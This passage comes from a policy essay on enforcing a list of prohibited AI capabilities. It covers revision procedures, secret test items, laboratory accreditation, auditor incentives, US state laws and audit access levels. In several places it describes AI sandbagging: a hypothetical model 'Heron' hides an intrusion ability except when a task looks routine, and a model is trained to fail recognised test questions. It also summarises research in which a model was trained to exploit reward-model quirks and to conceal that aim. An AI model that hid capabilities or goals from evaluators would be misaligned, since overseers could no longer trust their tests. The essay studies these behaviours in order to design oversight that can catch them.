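| US temporary scheduling | DEA's notice | Earliest possible order | 1 | 1.2-fold |
| EU bans on sexual material | Grok scandal | 2 December 2026 | 11 | 7-fold |
| EU bans on sexual material | Last incidents studied, May 2025 | 2 December 2026 | 18 | 23-fold |
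| Carbon monoxide in sport | Press report, July 2024 | 1 January 2026 | 18 | 23-fold |
| Novichok agents | Salisbury attack, March 2018 | 7 June 2020 | 27 | 108-fold |

The American figure is a legal minimum and excludes the time the DEA spends gathering evidence before it gives notice, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others.

### How much can change before an entry applies?

If an AI regulator copied the anti-doping timetable, a capability discovered just after one version of the list was final would not be prohibited for 15 months, with 12 months until the next version and 3 more until it took effect. A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup> in *t* months, so with a doubling time of four months it would grow 2<sup>15/4</sup>, or about 13-fold, in those 15 months. For a capability discovered halfway through the cycle, the delay would be nine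 months, enough for nearly fivefold growth. With quarterly revisions and one month's notice, the longest delay would be four months, and the quantity would only double.

Anthropic (2026), in *When AI builds itself*, gave a doubling time of roughly four months for the length of task that leading models can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At that rate, if the best model could do one-hour tasks when the list closed, the best model 15 months later could do tasks of about 13 hours.

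Some abilities have improved even more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, game-like environments whose rules an AI system has to work out for itself. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives 0.50% as the best score by a leading model at the test's release in March 2026. By 3 September, OpenAI's Astra had scored 62.7% on the foundation's like-for-like version of the test, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). If the regulator had proposed an entry based on this test in March, the score would have risen that far before a September meeting could approve the entry. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure danger, but it shows that a regulator can't assume a capability that barely exists now will still be minor six months later.

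The regulator doesn't need to revise the list every time models improve. The intrusion entry covers any model that breaks into at least a quarter of the networks, so a model 13 times as capable would still be covered. A delay in revising the list is dangerous mainly when a capability has no entry, or when models can cause harm in a way the existing test doesn't measure.

The regulator could also write some entries before any model has the capabilities they describe. Until one does, these entries cost developers little beyond the price of the tests, and the drafters don't have to write them during a crisis. But the drafters may guess wrong about what a capability will look like, so these entries should start in the notifiable grade.

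### Naming variants or describing a class

WADA's list of prohibited substances uses both enumerated entries, which name each prohibited item, and generic entries, which describe a class. UKAD explains that the five substances newly named as examples in the 2026 list were already prohibited as members of existing classes. Naming them gave athletes clearer warning without changing the rule. The Athletics Integrity Unit explains that another class covers every drug that no authority has approved for human use. A chemist who invents a new performance-enhancing drug therefore can't sell it as legal while WADA prepares next year's list.

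American law has a similar rule for street drugs. Under the Federal Analogue Act of 1986, a chemical intended for human consumption can count as a Schedule I drug if its structure is substantially similar to that of a drug in one of the two strictest schedules. The chemical must also have a substantially similar effect on the nervous system, or the seller must claim or intend that it does. The DEA therefore doesn't have to list every small variation on a molecule. But chemists can disagree about what "substantially similar" means, and a seller may not find out whether a chemical qualifies until the trial. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the substance was a controlled drug or an analogue, or knew the features that made it an analogue.

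A generic rule can also prohibit things that its drafters weren't worried about. WADA had long banned putting blood back into an athlete's body, and in 2026 it also banned drawing blood. UKAD points out that this covers bloodletting for haemochromatosis, a disorder in which the body stores too much iron, so patients now need an exemption. TASS notes that it also covers treatment with leeches. UKAD had to update its guide on 12 December, less than three weeks before the ban took effect, because WADA had clarified how the ban applies to blood taken for research. WADA had made a similar correction to the list a year earlier, when it exempted donation at accredited centres, as SwimSwam reported in *WADA Loosens Restrictions on Blood Donations In 2025 Prohibited Substances Updates*.

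A list of prohibited AI capabilities needs generic entries more than a list of drugs banned in sport does, because a developer can alter a model much more cheaply than a chemist can develop a new drug. The intrusion entry already has a generic clause, "comparable success against other defended systems", but an honest developer may not know what it covers.

Besides publishing examples, the regulator can give developers who ask whether the clause applies to their model a binding answer within perhaps 30 days. The first time it applies the clause to a new kind of system, it should impose the entry's conditions without a fine, unless the developer was plainly trying to evade the test. Waiving the fine would protect the public just as well, because the conditions keep the model away from attackers.

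Under the new EU bans, if a system isn't intended to make the prohibited images but could foreseeably do so, its provider may sell it only with "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Adequacy depends partly on the state of the art, so the duty becomes stricter as filters improve, without an amendment. But a provider can't tell from the text alone whether its current filter is good enough. A capability list could use similar wording for the conditions attached to an entry, but the threshold would still need a fixed number.

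### A revision procedure for AI

Laboratories, developers, other regulators and members of the public should be able to propose changes to the list. The European Commission relied partly on an incident database compiled mostly from news reports, and it acknowledged that the summaries were often too brief to classify. Such a database also helps little with capabilities that nobody has misused yet. An accredited laboratory that discovers a new danger while testing a model should therefore be required to report it, even if nothing on the list covers it.

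A technical panel could then advise the regulator on whether the capability meets the criteria for listing. The legislature doesn't have to vote on every entry. The EU has a faster method for updating its list of high-risk uses (such as screening job applicants), which are lawful if providers meet extra requirements. The Commission can amend that list itself, and the change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period either can extend by three more. An AI regulator could have the same power over conditional and notifiable entries, while the legislature votes on outright bans.

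Some changes need more consultation than others. The 2026 anti-doping list kept the daily limit for the asthma drug salmeterol but added a limit of 100 micrograms in any eight hours. Reducing the number of attempts per simulated network would be a similar change to an AI entry. It would affect which models pass, so developers should have a chance to comment. The laboratories should be able to replace an old network with an equally difficult new one at any time without consultation.

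The regulator might add an emergency entry if a laboratory found that Heron's successor could take over the controls of a simulated water plant. The laboratory would tell the regulator the same day, and the panel would have a week to judge whether the danger was severe and new. If so, the regulator would publish a temporary entry with its reasons. The entry would take effect after 30 days and expire after a year unless the regulator had completed the ordinary procedure. The developer could appeal, but the entry would stay in force during the appeal.

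Even 30 days' notice could defeat the purpose if the developer used it to publish the model's weights, because nobody could recall the copies. The regulator should therefore forbid publication of the weights from the day it announces the entry. The developer could keep selling access through its own servers during the notice period, since it can withdraw that access later. An official could abuse this power, for example to keep a foreign competitor out of the market. Requiring the panel to agree and the regulator to publish its reasons would make abuse harder.

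Even with a one-year limit, repeated extensions can easily keep a temporary entry in place, as happened with the fentanyl listing, or a busy regulator might let a necessary entry lapse. A single six-month extension, available only if the regulator has already published a draft of the permanent entry, would reduce both risks.

Removing entries is likely to get less attention than adding them. Most respondents to the European Commission's consultation did not call for removing any existing prohibition. But WADA does remove prohibitions. In 2025 it stopped banning beta-blockers, which slow the heart, in skiing and snowboarding, according to Jurnalul's *A intrat în vigoare lista substanțelor interzise pentru 2025* (2025). Every AI entry should have a review date, perhaps two years after it takes effect, when the regulator has to justify keeping it.

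The European Commission can remove a use from the EU's high-risk list only if it shows that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it wouldn't reduce the overall level of protection. Some AI capabilities could meet that test if defences improved. For instance, if utilities replaced the control systems that Heron's successor can attack, the water-plant entry might no longer be needed.

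A weaker argument for removal is that anyone can already download a model with the same capability. Restricting one more model may then achieve little, but if the regulator always accepted this argument, a developer could get an entry removed by publishing weights. The regulator would usually do better to raise the threshold to just above what the downloadable models can do. If it does remove an entry, it could first make the capability notifiable for a year, so that it would still hear about any model that proved more dangerous than expected.

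### What to publish and what to keep secret

Developers have to know the rules, so the regulator should publish each entry with its threshold, testing conditions, reasons for listing and review date. It should also publish the notifiable capabilities, as WADA does with substances it monitors but does not prohibit.

The test items themselves need to stay secret. With an ordinary benchmark, the worry is that a developer will train its model on the questions to raise its score. A developer facing a prohibition wants a low score, so it might train the model to recognise the questions and fail them. For the intrusion entry, the regulator could publish two or three sample networks and a full description of how it builds the others, but keep the test networks private. Questions about chemical or biological weapons also need to stay secret because they could help somebody build such a weapon.

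Keeping test items secret makes mistakes in them harder to find. Public benchmarks have often turned out to contain faulty questions, and a developer that can't see the test can't show that a test network was impossible to defend or that the scoring was wrong. Outside experts should check the items under a confidentiality agreement before any laboratory uses them. A developer that disputes its result should be able to see the items used to test its model. The regulator should then retire those items and publish any that are harmless.

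Every dispute therefore uses up test material. Suppose the regulator has 100 networks and draws 20 at random for each test. If it didn't retire the 20 that a developer had seen, four of them, on average, would turn up in that developer's next test. Retiring them avoids this, but the regulator then has to budget for building 20 more.

Publishing an entry can reveal dangerous information. Adding the Novichok agents to the Chemical Weapons Convention required a public description of their chemical structures. This probably revealed little, because Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist from the Soviet programme, had already published structures in a 2008 memoir. Most AI entries would reveal even less, because they describe a result, such as taking over a water plant, rather than a way to achieve it. If a precise biological entry would point to a promising method, the regulator could publish a general description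 and give the details confidentially to laboratories and to developers whose models might be covered. It should do this rarely, because courts and the public can't easily check a rule whose details are secret.

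## Choosing, accrediting and paying the laboratories

A regulator that keeps its test networks secret from developers still has to give them to the laboratories that run the tests. These laboratories largely decide whether a model like Heron goes on general sale, so they must be able to find a listed capability and have no reason to overlook it. Other sectors have well-tried ways of checking a laboratory's ability. Independence is harder to secure because it depends on who chooses and pays the laboratory.

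### Checking that a laboratory is competent

Testing laboratories of all kinds, from those that analyse urine to those that test concrete, work under the same international standard, ISO/IEC 17025. An accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, sends assessors to check that a laboratory meets the standard. They look at staff training, equipment, records and protections against outside pressure. They also check whether the laboratory has validated its methods, which means showing that each one measures what it is supposed to, and whether it has worked out how uncertain its results are. Accreditation covers only the tests named in the laboratory's certificate. A laboratory accredited to measure lead in water can't issue accredited results on bacteria until assessors have examined that work too.

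Much of this would also apply to AI. Assessors could check that a laboratory records every prompt and tool it uses, and that two of its teams get similar scores for the same model. A water laboratory can also buy a reference sample that contains a known amount of lead, but nobody sells an equivalent for AI, such as a model certified to break into 6 of 20 networks. Elicitation also depends on the tester's ingenuity, as the bomb instructions in Morse code showed. Assessors can confirm that testers followed their procedure, but they can't easily tell whether better testers would have found more.

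A skilled laboratory can also measure the wrong thing. Raji and colleagues give the example of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which regularly tested face recognition software but for years did not measure whether accuracy differed between demographic groups. Some of the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. The institute began to look into this only after outside researchers found such differences.

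In anti-doping, WADA deals with part of the problem by testing the laboratories. A laboratory needs ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation before WADA will accredit it, and WADA then sends it samples whose contents WADA already knows. With a *blind* sample, the staff know that WADA is checking their work but not what the sample contains. A *double-blind* sample arrives looking like an ordinary athlete's sample, so WADA can check how the staff work on a normal day. Missing a banned substance counts against the laboratory, and so does reporting one that isn't there, which could end an innocent athlete's career. WADA can suspend or revoke the accreditation of a laboratory that makes serious errors.

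The nearest AI counterpart is an auditing game described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, deliberately gave a language model an objective that its users would not want. Developers often train such models using a reward model, a second program that scores answers by how likely people are to prefer them. The researchers invented about fifty quirks for reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the language model on documents describing them. They then trained it to exploit some of the quirks, and it began to exploit others that it had seen only in the documents. This suggested that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from the reward model, whatever the user wanted. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this aim.

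Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three could examine its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included prompting the model in ways meant to expose the objective, searching the training data and analysing the model's internal activity. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, as a customer would, and did not find it.

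Because the researchers had planted the objective, they could mark each team right or wrong, which is rarely possible after a real audit. But they used only one model, and they planted an objective rather than a capability from the prohibited list. Only one team had restricted access, so its failure could partly reflect its skill or luck. The test was blind but not double-blind, since every team had been told to look for something. Testers who examine ordinary commercial models and usually find nothing may not search as hard.

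A regulator could turn the game into a proficiency test for the intrusion entry. It would start with a model known to break into 8 of the 20 networks, then train it to fail unless the task looked like routine maintenance, as Heron did. The regulator would give each laboratory a copy, along with some models that had no hidden ability, and compare the reported scores with the true ones. The laboratories would need the same access as in a real audit, or the regulator couldn't tell poor testers from good testers with too little access.

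A few planted models wouldn't be enough. If a laboratory misses one hidden capability in five, it still has a 33% chance (0.8<sup>5</sup>) of finding the capabilities in all five planted models, and the regulator would need to plant 14 to bring that chance below 5%. Doping laboratories can easily handle that many extra samples, because WADA's standard has required each of them to analyse at least 3,000 a year, but an AI laboratory may test only a few dozen models. Its staff would also have heard of most companies able to train a leading model, so they would probably notice a fake submission from an unknown company. A double-blind test would therefore need a developer willing to submit the planted model under its own name, perhaps as a supposed update.

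### Why competent auditors report the wrong result

A competent laboratory can still report false results if somebody else dictates them. Moscow's anti-doping laboratory had skilled chemists and accreditation from the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA). But in 2016 Richard McLaren, a Canadian lawyer whom WADA had appointed to investigate, reported that the laboratory had passed off positive samples as negative on the instructions of Russia's sports ministry. By then WADA had withdrawn the accreditation.

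Commercial pressure can have a similar effect without anybody giving orders. Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid an agency to rate each bundle, and investors relied on the rating. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* describes how a bank went to a more compliant competitor when an employee at one agency doubted that a bundle deserved the top rating. The US government had officially recognised these agencies, but the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, found in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's had given its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

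Letting developers choose laboratories can distort results even when every laboratory is honest. If a developer could commission tests from three laboratories and submit only the best result, a model with a 24% chance of passing the intrusion test by luck would have a 56% chance of passing at least once. A regulator that lets developers choose should at least require them to register each test before it starts and submit every result.

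The best evidence on how to correct these incentives comes from factories in Gujarat, India. State rules required heavily polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 plants, run with the state's pollution regulator. About half the plants kept the old arrangement. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and a separate technical team repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more if their readings proved accurate.

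Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when 59% did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), mainly because the dirtiest ones cleaned up. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. So the main problem seems to have been how the plants hired and paid auditors, rather than a few dishonest firms.

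The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment or repeated measurement would achieve without the other. A regulator that wanted the same result would be wise to copy all the changes.

Smoke from a chimney varies from day to day, but a second laboratory can test an exact copy of an AI model, which should make measurements easier to repeat. The second laboratory may still get a higher score only because its testers are better at drawing out the model's capabilities. The regulator would have to read the records of both tests before concluding that the first laboratory had been lenient.

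### What the law requires in California and Illinois

American states have begun to regulate AI auditors, but their laws so far mostly cover compliance audits. A compliance auditor checks whether a company has done what a law or its own published plan requires, while a capability tester finds out what the model can do. The results can be very different. Suppose Heron's maker had published a plan to run its own test on 20 simulated networks before each release. The company ran the test and Heron scored 0, so a compliance auditor could correctly certify that the company had followed its plan, even though the outside laboratory got Heron into 9 networks.

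Illinois has the strictest audit requirement in force or due to take effect. Under the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, the largest developers must have an independent audit every year from 2028. The auditor reports on whether the developer is implementing its own safety framework as required, according to Ya Libnan's *Newsom’s big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), but doesn't have to test the model.

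Illinois requires auditors to work consistently with generally accepted auditing standards and to have demonstrated competence, including experience with people who have technical expertise in the safety of the most advanced models, according to an opinion article in The Korea Times. An auditor must not share a financial interest with the developer. There is no licence, registry or professional board. James and Chase Malackowski, who wrote the article, run an AI assurance company and so stand to gain from the demand they describe, but the shortage they identify is real. Accounting firms know how to check an organisation against written rules but would have to hire people who understand the models. Specialist evaluators have that understanding but don't usually certify compliance.

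The Malackowskis add that many evaluators have research relationships with the companies they would audit, and that Illinois forbids this. The claim about Illinois seems too strong, because a research partnership doesn't necessarily involve a shared financial interest. The state may have to clarify this before 2028.

California has made rules for AI auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire them. The law, published in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), will bar unregistered auditors from offering or conducting a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so a laboratory that only measures what models can do may not have to register. To register, an auditor must pay a fee and supply its contact details, any accreditations, a description of its services and its standard procedure,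 from which it may remove trade secrets. The state issues a registration number without first examining the auditor's work, and its website must make clear that registration is not an endorsement.

AB 1405's independence rules bar an auditor from evaluating its own work or having an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, although an ordinary fee doesn't count. People who had a major part in the work under audit can't join the audit team within 12 months of leaving the company. The rule for auditors who move to the company is weaker. It only stops them from seeking or accepting a job there while they are working on the audit, whereas earlier versions of the bill would have stopped them from taking one for 12 months afterward. Licensed accountants count as meeting the independence rules if they follow those of their own profession.

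CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) covers a companion law that creates a higher, voluntary tier of "independent verification organisations". The state may give this title to auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. This work is closer to capability testing than compliance audits are, and auditors needn't do compliance audits to register. Applicants must describe the benchmarks and methods they will use. The state can suspend or remove them for reasons including conflicts of interest, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity. The company they assess may pay them the market rate, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. An earlier draft barred any financial, operational or management dependence on that company. The final text still bars operational and management dependence, but it allows financial dependence if the auditors manage the conflict so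 that it doesn't affect their judgement.

The legislature gave the state until January 2028 to publish the criteria for verification organisations and until January 2029 to open the registry. California Governor Gavin Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed on 18 September 2026, brings the criteria deadline forward to 1 May 2027 and the registry deadline to 1 December 2027. The law firm's summary on Mondaq gives both dates for the registry, but the order's registry deadline is the December one. Auditors can still work unregistered until 2029.

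The order also asked for advice on stronger laws, which led to the report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, dated 16 November. Its recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts on them, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes a proposal to make companies undergo independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment. Under the report's plan, the state would license the testers and could revoke their licences. The testers would have to turn state standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings. The report recommends only that California *consider* having officials assign the testers instead of letting companies hire them, according to CalMatters.

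| Measure | Status in November 2026 | What the auditor examines | Does anyone have to be audited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Law, with audits from 2028 | Whether the developer follows its own safety framework | Yes, the largest developers, every year |
| California AB 1405 | Law, with compulsory registration of auditors from 2029 | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | Not under this law |
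| California SB 813 | Law, with criteria due in May 2027 | Risks of AI systems and models | No |
| Massachusetts Senate bill | Bill | The models themselves | Yes, every four months |
| California's November report | Recommendation | Models, from training to deployment | Yes |

The two measures that would require companies to have their models tested are the only ones that are not law. Ya Libnan reports that Anthropic has backed the Massachusetts bill, that OpenAI has backed a narrower version, and that both companies endorsed California's two laws.

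The laws also differ from the recommendations on who sees the result. AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the company a report that includes any gaps in the evidence or access the auditor had, and to keep its records for ten years, but doesn't require it to send the report to the state. A company that controls publication can select what the public reads. Raji and colleagues mention HireVue, a maker of hiring software, as a case where a company's control over publication led to conflicting accounts of what its hired auditor had found. Johnson reported that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 urging developers to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. For a prohibited-capability list, the laboratory should send its findings to the regulator and the developer at the same time.

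### The argument over a market in auditors

California's verification organisations resemble an idea that Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic described in 2023. A government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses private organisations to check for them. Each developer chooses which organisation will check it, and the government can take away an organisation's licence if its clients don't achieve the required outcomes. Fathom, a non-profit, has promoted a version in which developers join voluntarily and get some protection from lawsuits in return. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argues that the arrangement would separate factual questions about a model from political decisions about what to do. Supporters also expect the private organisations to compete by inventing better tests.

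Scholl, a policy analyst, thinks the organisations would compete on speed and price instead. An auditor that does more than the minimum is slower and more expensive, and its clients can go elsewhere. He doubts that the fear of losing a licence would prevent this, because the punishment may come many years after the lenient report or not at all. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, paid a fine of only $745,000. Arthur Andersen did lose its clients after it approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that turned out to be a fraud, but governments have since been reluctant to let another large accounting firm fail.

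An example with invented figures shows how likely discovery must be to deter lenient reports. Suppose a laboratory expects to earn $3 million from a developer over the next three years, but would lose the client if it wrote a strict report. Its licence is worth $20 million. If the regulator has a 5% chance of discovering a lenient report and revoking the licence, the expected cost of leniency is $1 million, so leniency is profitable. It becomes unprofitable once the chance of discovery exceeds 15%. The regulator could reach that level by having a second laboratory repeat a fifth of all tests, provided that the repeats exposed at least three in four lenient reports. Alternatively, the regulator could assign the laboratories itself. The developer could then no longer reward leniency with more work, so a much smaller chance of discovery would be enough.

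Evaluators report such pressure, and it doesn't come only from fees. METR has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. But Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, told Johnson that evaluators had said much the same to her. Changing who pays therefore won't be enough to remove the pressure as long as developers can refuse to let a particular laboratory back in.

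Private testing works in some industries where manufacturers pay for it. The Malackowskis point to Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in Chicago in 1894, when faulty wiring was burning down buildings. But fire insurers supported the laboratory and would have lost money if it had approved dangerous products. With AI, a cyberattack may harm people who have no connection to the developer or its customer. Scholl argues that some buyers would therefore see a lightly checked model as an advantage. Insurers could change that by charging lower premiums to developers who get credible outside tests. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, like this idea but warn that it would need strong liability laws and that such widespread risks will be hard to insure.

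Making audits compulsory stops developers from skipping them, but it can also encourage box-ticking. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Johnson that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only because the law requires it. Bauer-Kahan takes the opposite view, that strong legal requirements prevent tests done for show. They may be talking about different kinds of rules. A company can satisfy a duty to "have an audit" with a superficial one, but that is harder when the list entry specifies the networks, the number of attempts and the score.

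The critics seem to be right about markets in which developers choose their testers, but governments don't have to do all the testing. Gujarat's auditors were private firms before and after the reform, and they became more truthful when the plants could no longer pick and pay them. Hadfield was one of the four experts California consulted for the November report, which suggests that support for private verification is compatible with letting the state assign the work.

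### Who pays, and who assigns the work

The evaluation sector is still small. Koivula and Tlaie call its funding "brittle and unsustainable", because many evaluators are small organisations that depend on the companies they assess or on unpredictable charitable money. In 2023, the British government committed £100 million to start the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, and leading AI companies and philanthropists announced a fund of just over $10 million for safety research, including better ways to evaluate models.

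Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In mid-2025 the leading companies were spending between $19 billion and $100 billion each, so each would have contributed roughly $10 million to $50 million. Koivula and Tlaie compare these amounts with what a large American company pays its financial auditors. If a thorough test of one model cost $2 million, a figure chosen only for illustration, the smallest contribution would pay for five tests a year. Testing one model every four months, as in the Massachusetts bill, would require three.

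If the levy is based on capital spending, a developer could avoid most of it by renting computing instead of building data centres. A levy on all computing used to train and run the most advanced models, owned or rented, would be harder to avoid.

Anthropic has endorsed pooling, according to Johnson, and so has Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, who fears a repeat of what happened with bond ratings. Koivula and Tlaie would like an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to start the fund but an independent non-profit to run it. The separation matters because a fund whose board the developers controlled could pass over strict laboratories as easily as a single developer could. California's November report proposes a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, but the state would spend the money on CalCompute, a public computing service.

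Whoever manages the money also needs a rule for assigning laboratories. Lawmakers have found this step difficult before. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to new securities backed by loans, but the final law ordered only a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never introduced such a system. Scholl points out that if the work were assigned at random, laboratories would lose the incentive to compete by developing better tests, because a careless laboratory would get as many contracts as an excellent one.

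The regulator could keep some competition by assigning models to laboratories according to their proficiency test results. If one laboratory found nine of ten planted capabilities and another found six, the first could have a 60% chance of receiving each new model and the second 40%. A laboratory would then gain work by finding more capabilities, whatever developers thought of it. The scores should also penalize false alarms, or a laboratory could raise its share by reporting capabilities that aren't there.

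However, a lottery only works if there are enough laboratories to choose from. Gujarat had many auditors, but perhaps only three or four laboratories can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, and one of them may have worked for the developer recently. Koivula and Tlaie suggest rotating evaluators after a set period so that they don't grow too close to one company, but that also requires spare laboratories. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, concludes that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. The report's list of contributors illustrates how few specialists there are. One person who wrote or advised on it has since moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to the California agency that advises on AI emergencies.

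Strict rules against conflicts of interest would shrink the pool further. Former employees of AI companies often understand the models best, and some still own shares that they can't yet sell. The regulator could let them work as testers but keep them away from their former employer's models. A ban on testers joining a company for a year after auditing it would also be reasonable, although laboratories would have to pay enough to keep their staff.

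The country that tested Heron could combine these measures as follows. Its regulator charges every large developer a levy and pays the laboratories a fixed fee per test. For each entry on the list, it excludes laboratories that have worked for the developer in the past two years and draws one of the rest at random, giving better odds to those that do well on planted models. A second laboratory repeats one test in five, and the first doesn't know which. The developer can object to a laboratory with a demonstrable conflict of interest, but must otherwise admit whichever one is drawn. If only one laboratory is eligible, a government team does the repeat. That team has no clients to please, but ministers who want a national company to succeed may pressure it, so the regulator occasionally has a foreign laboratory check its work.

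## Getting access to the system and testing it safely

In the invented country, Heron's maker gave the laboratory the model's weights. Real developers have mostly decided for themselves what to show outside testers, and until recently they showed little. Deeper access lets a laboratory rule out more prohibited capabilities, but it also puts trade secrets and dangerous models within reach of more people.

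### What each kind of access can establish

A laboratory that can only query the finished product, as a customer does, can't tell whether an attempt failed because of the model or because a filter blocked it. In the auditing game described earlier, the team limited to queries was the only one that missed the planted objective. Queries are still useful because they show what customers get.

Turning the safeguards off lets the laboratory measure the model instead of its filters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that putting an upper bound on a system's risks requires testing a version without guardrails. A developer can supply a "helpful-only" model, which complies with any request, but the laboratory then has to trust that this version is as capable as the one on sale.

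Testers who can work with the model's weights don't have to trust the developer as much. They can fine-tune away the refusals themselves and study the model's activations during a task for signs that it is performing below its ability. They can do this on the developer's machines, so the developer doesn't have to send the weights elsewhere.

Training records can show what no test of the model would, such as whether the developer trained it on tasks like those in the test, or trained a stronger model that it never submitted. Auditors can look for hidden models by compute accounting, which compares the computing power a company had with the amount its declared work used. Suppose a developer's chips could have done 100 units of work in a quarter, and the developer declares 70 for training and 20 for serving customers. The other 10 may be idle time, or they could be a hidden training run a seventh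 as large as all the declared ones together. Brundage and colleagues warn that this accounting is technically difficult, so auditors doing less thorough audits will probably have to trust the company's figures.

Staff can tell testers which records to ask for and which results worried them, but their opinions are poor measurements. When METR studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models, employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the answers very weak evidence, partly because a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR estimated that the company as a whole was about two times faster.

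To test the intrusion entry, a laboratory needs the system's weights, or at least the ability to fine-tune a version without safeguards. Access to records and staff becomes important when a result looks odd, as when Heron handled each step of an attack well but failed to carry out the whole attack.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much confidence an outsider can have in the conclusion.

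| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it cannot detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions, with filters on or off | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation; undisclosed models; intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
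| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to internals, all safeguards removable, samples of training logs, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models, records and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Compromised monitoring; collusion among several parties; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
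| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by separate teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

AAL-1 represented the best auditing practice in January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for leading AI systems in general. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies with the most advanced models. They call AAL-4 infeasible today and AAL-3 at least very difficult, though their summary describes both as not yet feasible. They think AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 with heavy investment, but they are unsure of both dates. They also describe their cost estimates as loose.

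The levels apply to audits of whole companies, whereas a laboratory enforcing a list mostly needs to know about one model. For Heron, the model access that AAL-2 provides would be enough. Testers could remove every safeguard, spend months investigating suspected sandbagging, and skip the review of the company's governance. AAL-1 might have been too shallow, because the testers discovered Heron's ability only after rebuilding the networks.

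Even a perfect AAL-2 test of Heron would reveal nothing about a stronger model the company had withheld. Developers have many versions at once, including research models, previews for partners and models adapted for a single customer, and an auditor may see only the best-behaved. Until AAL-3 becomes practical, the regulator will have to rely on a legal duty to declare every powerful model, with penalties for leaving one out and protection for employees who report it.

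A developer may also refuse access. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors count a refusal without adequate justification against the developer, as financial auditors do. A regulator could go further and treat the model as listed until the testing laboratory gets the access it needs.

The developer wants to keep its weights secret, and the regulator wants to hide its test networks from the developer. If the laboratory runs the test on the developer's machines, the developer may be able to watch. If the laboratory uses its own machines, the developer has to trust it with the weights. Secure enclaves, which are sealed-off areas of a computer chip, may eventually protect both the weights and the test networks. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this with software called PySyft, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. For now, the regulator could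 provide a test site that neither the developer nor the laboratory controls.

### Deep access at Anthropic

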